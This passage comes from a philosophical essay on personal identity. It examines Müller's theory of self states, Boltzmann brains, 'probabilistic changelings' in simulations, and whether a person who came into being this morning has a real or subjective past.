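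Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains are almost completely uncorrelated with their surroundings. Such a brain's next inputs are like a series of coin tosses, and the shortest way to describe them is to list every result. A brain on a planet shares a history with its surroundings, so its new experiences tend to fit its old ones. Müller accepts that there could be *deceiving self states*, in which the conscious part suggests an ordinary life but the unconscious part shows that the person is, say, a brain in a vat. He claims only that typical Boltzmann brains are not in such states.

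That seems to answer the objection about typical Boltzmann brains, but the woman is aware of only part of her self state. Many self states share that conscious part, and some of them are deceiving. Müller's theory therefore replaces her uncertainty about which body she is with uncertainty about which self state she is in. McQueen and Müller agree that more work is needed on how she should make predictions from the part she is aware of.

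Müller's theory also allows a new kind of replacement. In his example, we run a simulation of a woman called Charlie and suddenly put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. The simulated Charlie is astonished. But under the theory, Charlie's next experience depends only on her self state, which makes a morning without a rabbit far more likely. Müller concludes that Charlie has probably gone on living in a world without one. He calls the astonished woman in the simulation a *probabilistic changeling*, after the creatures that people once thought demons left in place of human babies. She is conscious and feels that she has always been Charlie. So although the theory makes it a mistake to ask which copy one is, it still implies that someone can take another person's place without anybody observing it.

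### Whether there was a Monday

Someone who accepts the pattern view despite these problems need not worry about an undetectable swap. On that view, the woman in the bed is the person who burned the rice, and she may not mind much that her body is new.

The view doesn't help if the woman came into being this morning along with the rest of the world, because nobody burnt any rice on Monday and there is no earlier woman for her to be. *A Perfect Resurrection* describes an offer in which you must kill your family, after which someone will erase your memory of it and give you the illusion that they are alive and happy. You would notice nothing wrong afterwards, but most people would refuse, because they want their family to be alive and not just to seem so. The post uses this example against Bensinger's view of teleporters, but it is less convincing there because he denies that the traveller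 dies. It is more convincing when applied to the past, because whether the quarrel happened does not depend on who counts as the same person.

Müller's first postulate goes further than the pattern view. In the 2024 version, the self state determines "all inferences to be drawn about its past or future", but those inferences could be wrong about the past. In the 2026 version, it determines everything about the person's subjective past. This is true in the bit model because the state 0101 can only have followed 010, which can only have followed 01. A woman in state 0101 has those earlier states as her past, even if the only brain that represents her formed a minute ago.

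This would give her a subjective Monday, but not necessarily a brother or a pan, because those belong to the external world, which in Müller's theory is only an approximation. It also depends on the bit model's assumption that nobody forgets anything. Müller calls this assumption unrealistic and is working on a version without it. Once people can forget, a Monday on which the woman quarrelled with her brother and a Monday on which she dreamt the quarrel could lead to the same self state on Tuesday. If her present state still determined everything about her subjective past, there would be no fact about which Monday she had lived through. Łukasiewicz thought much the same about events that have left no trace.
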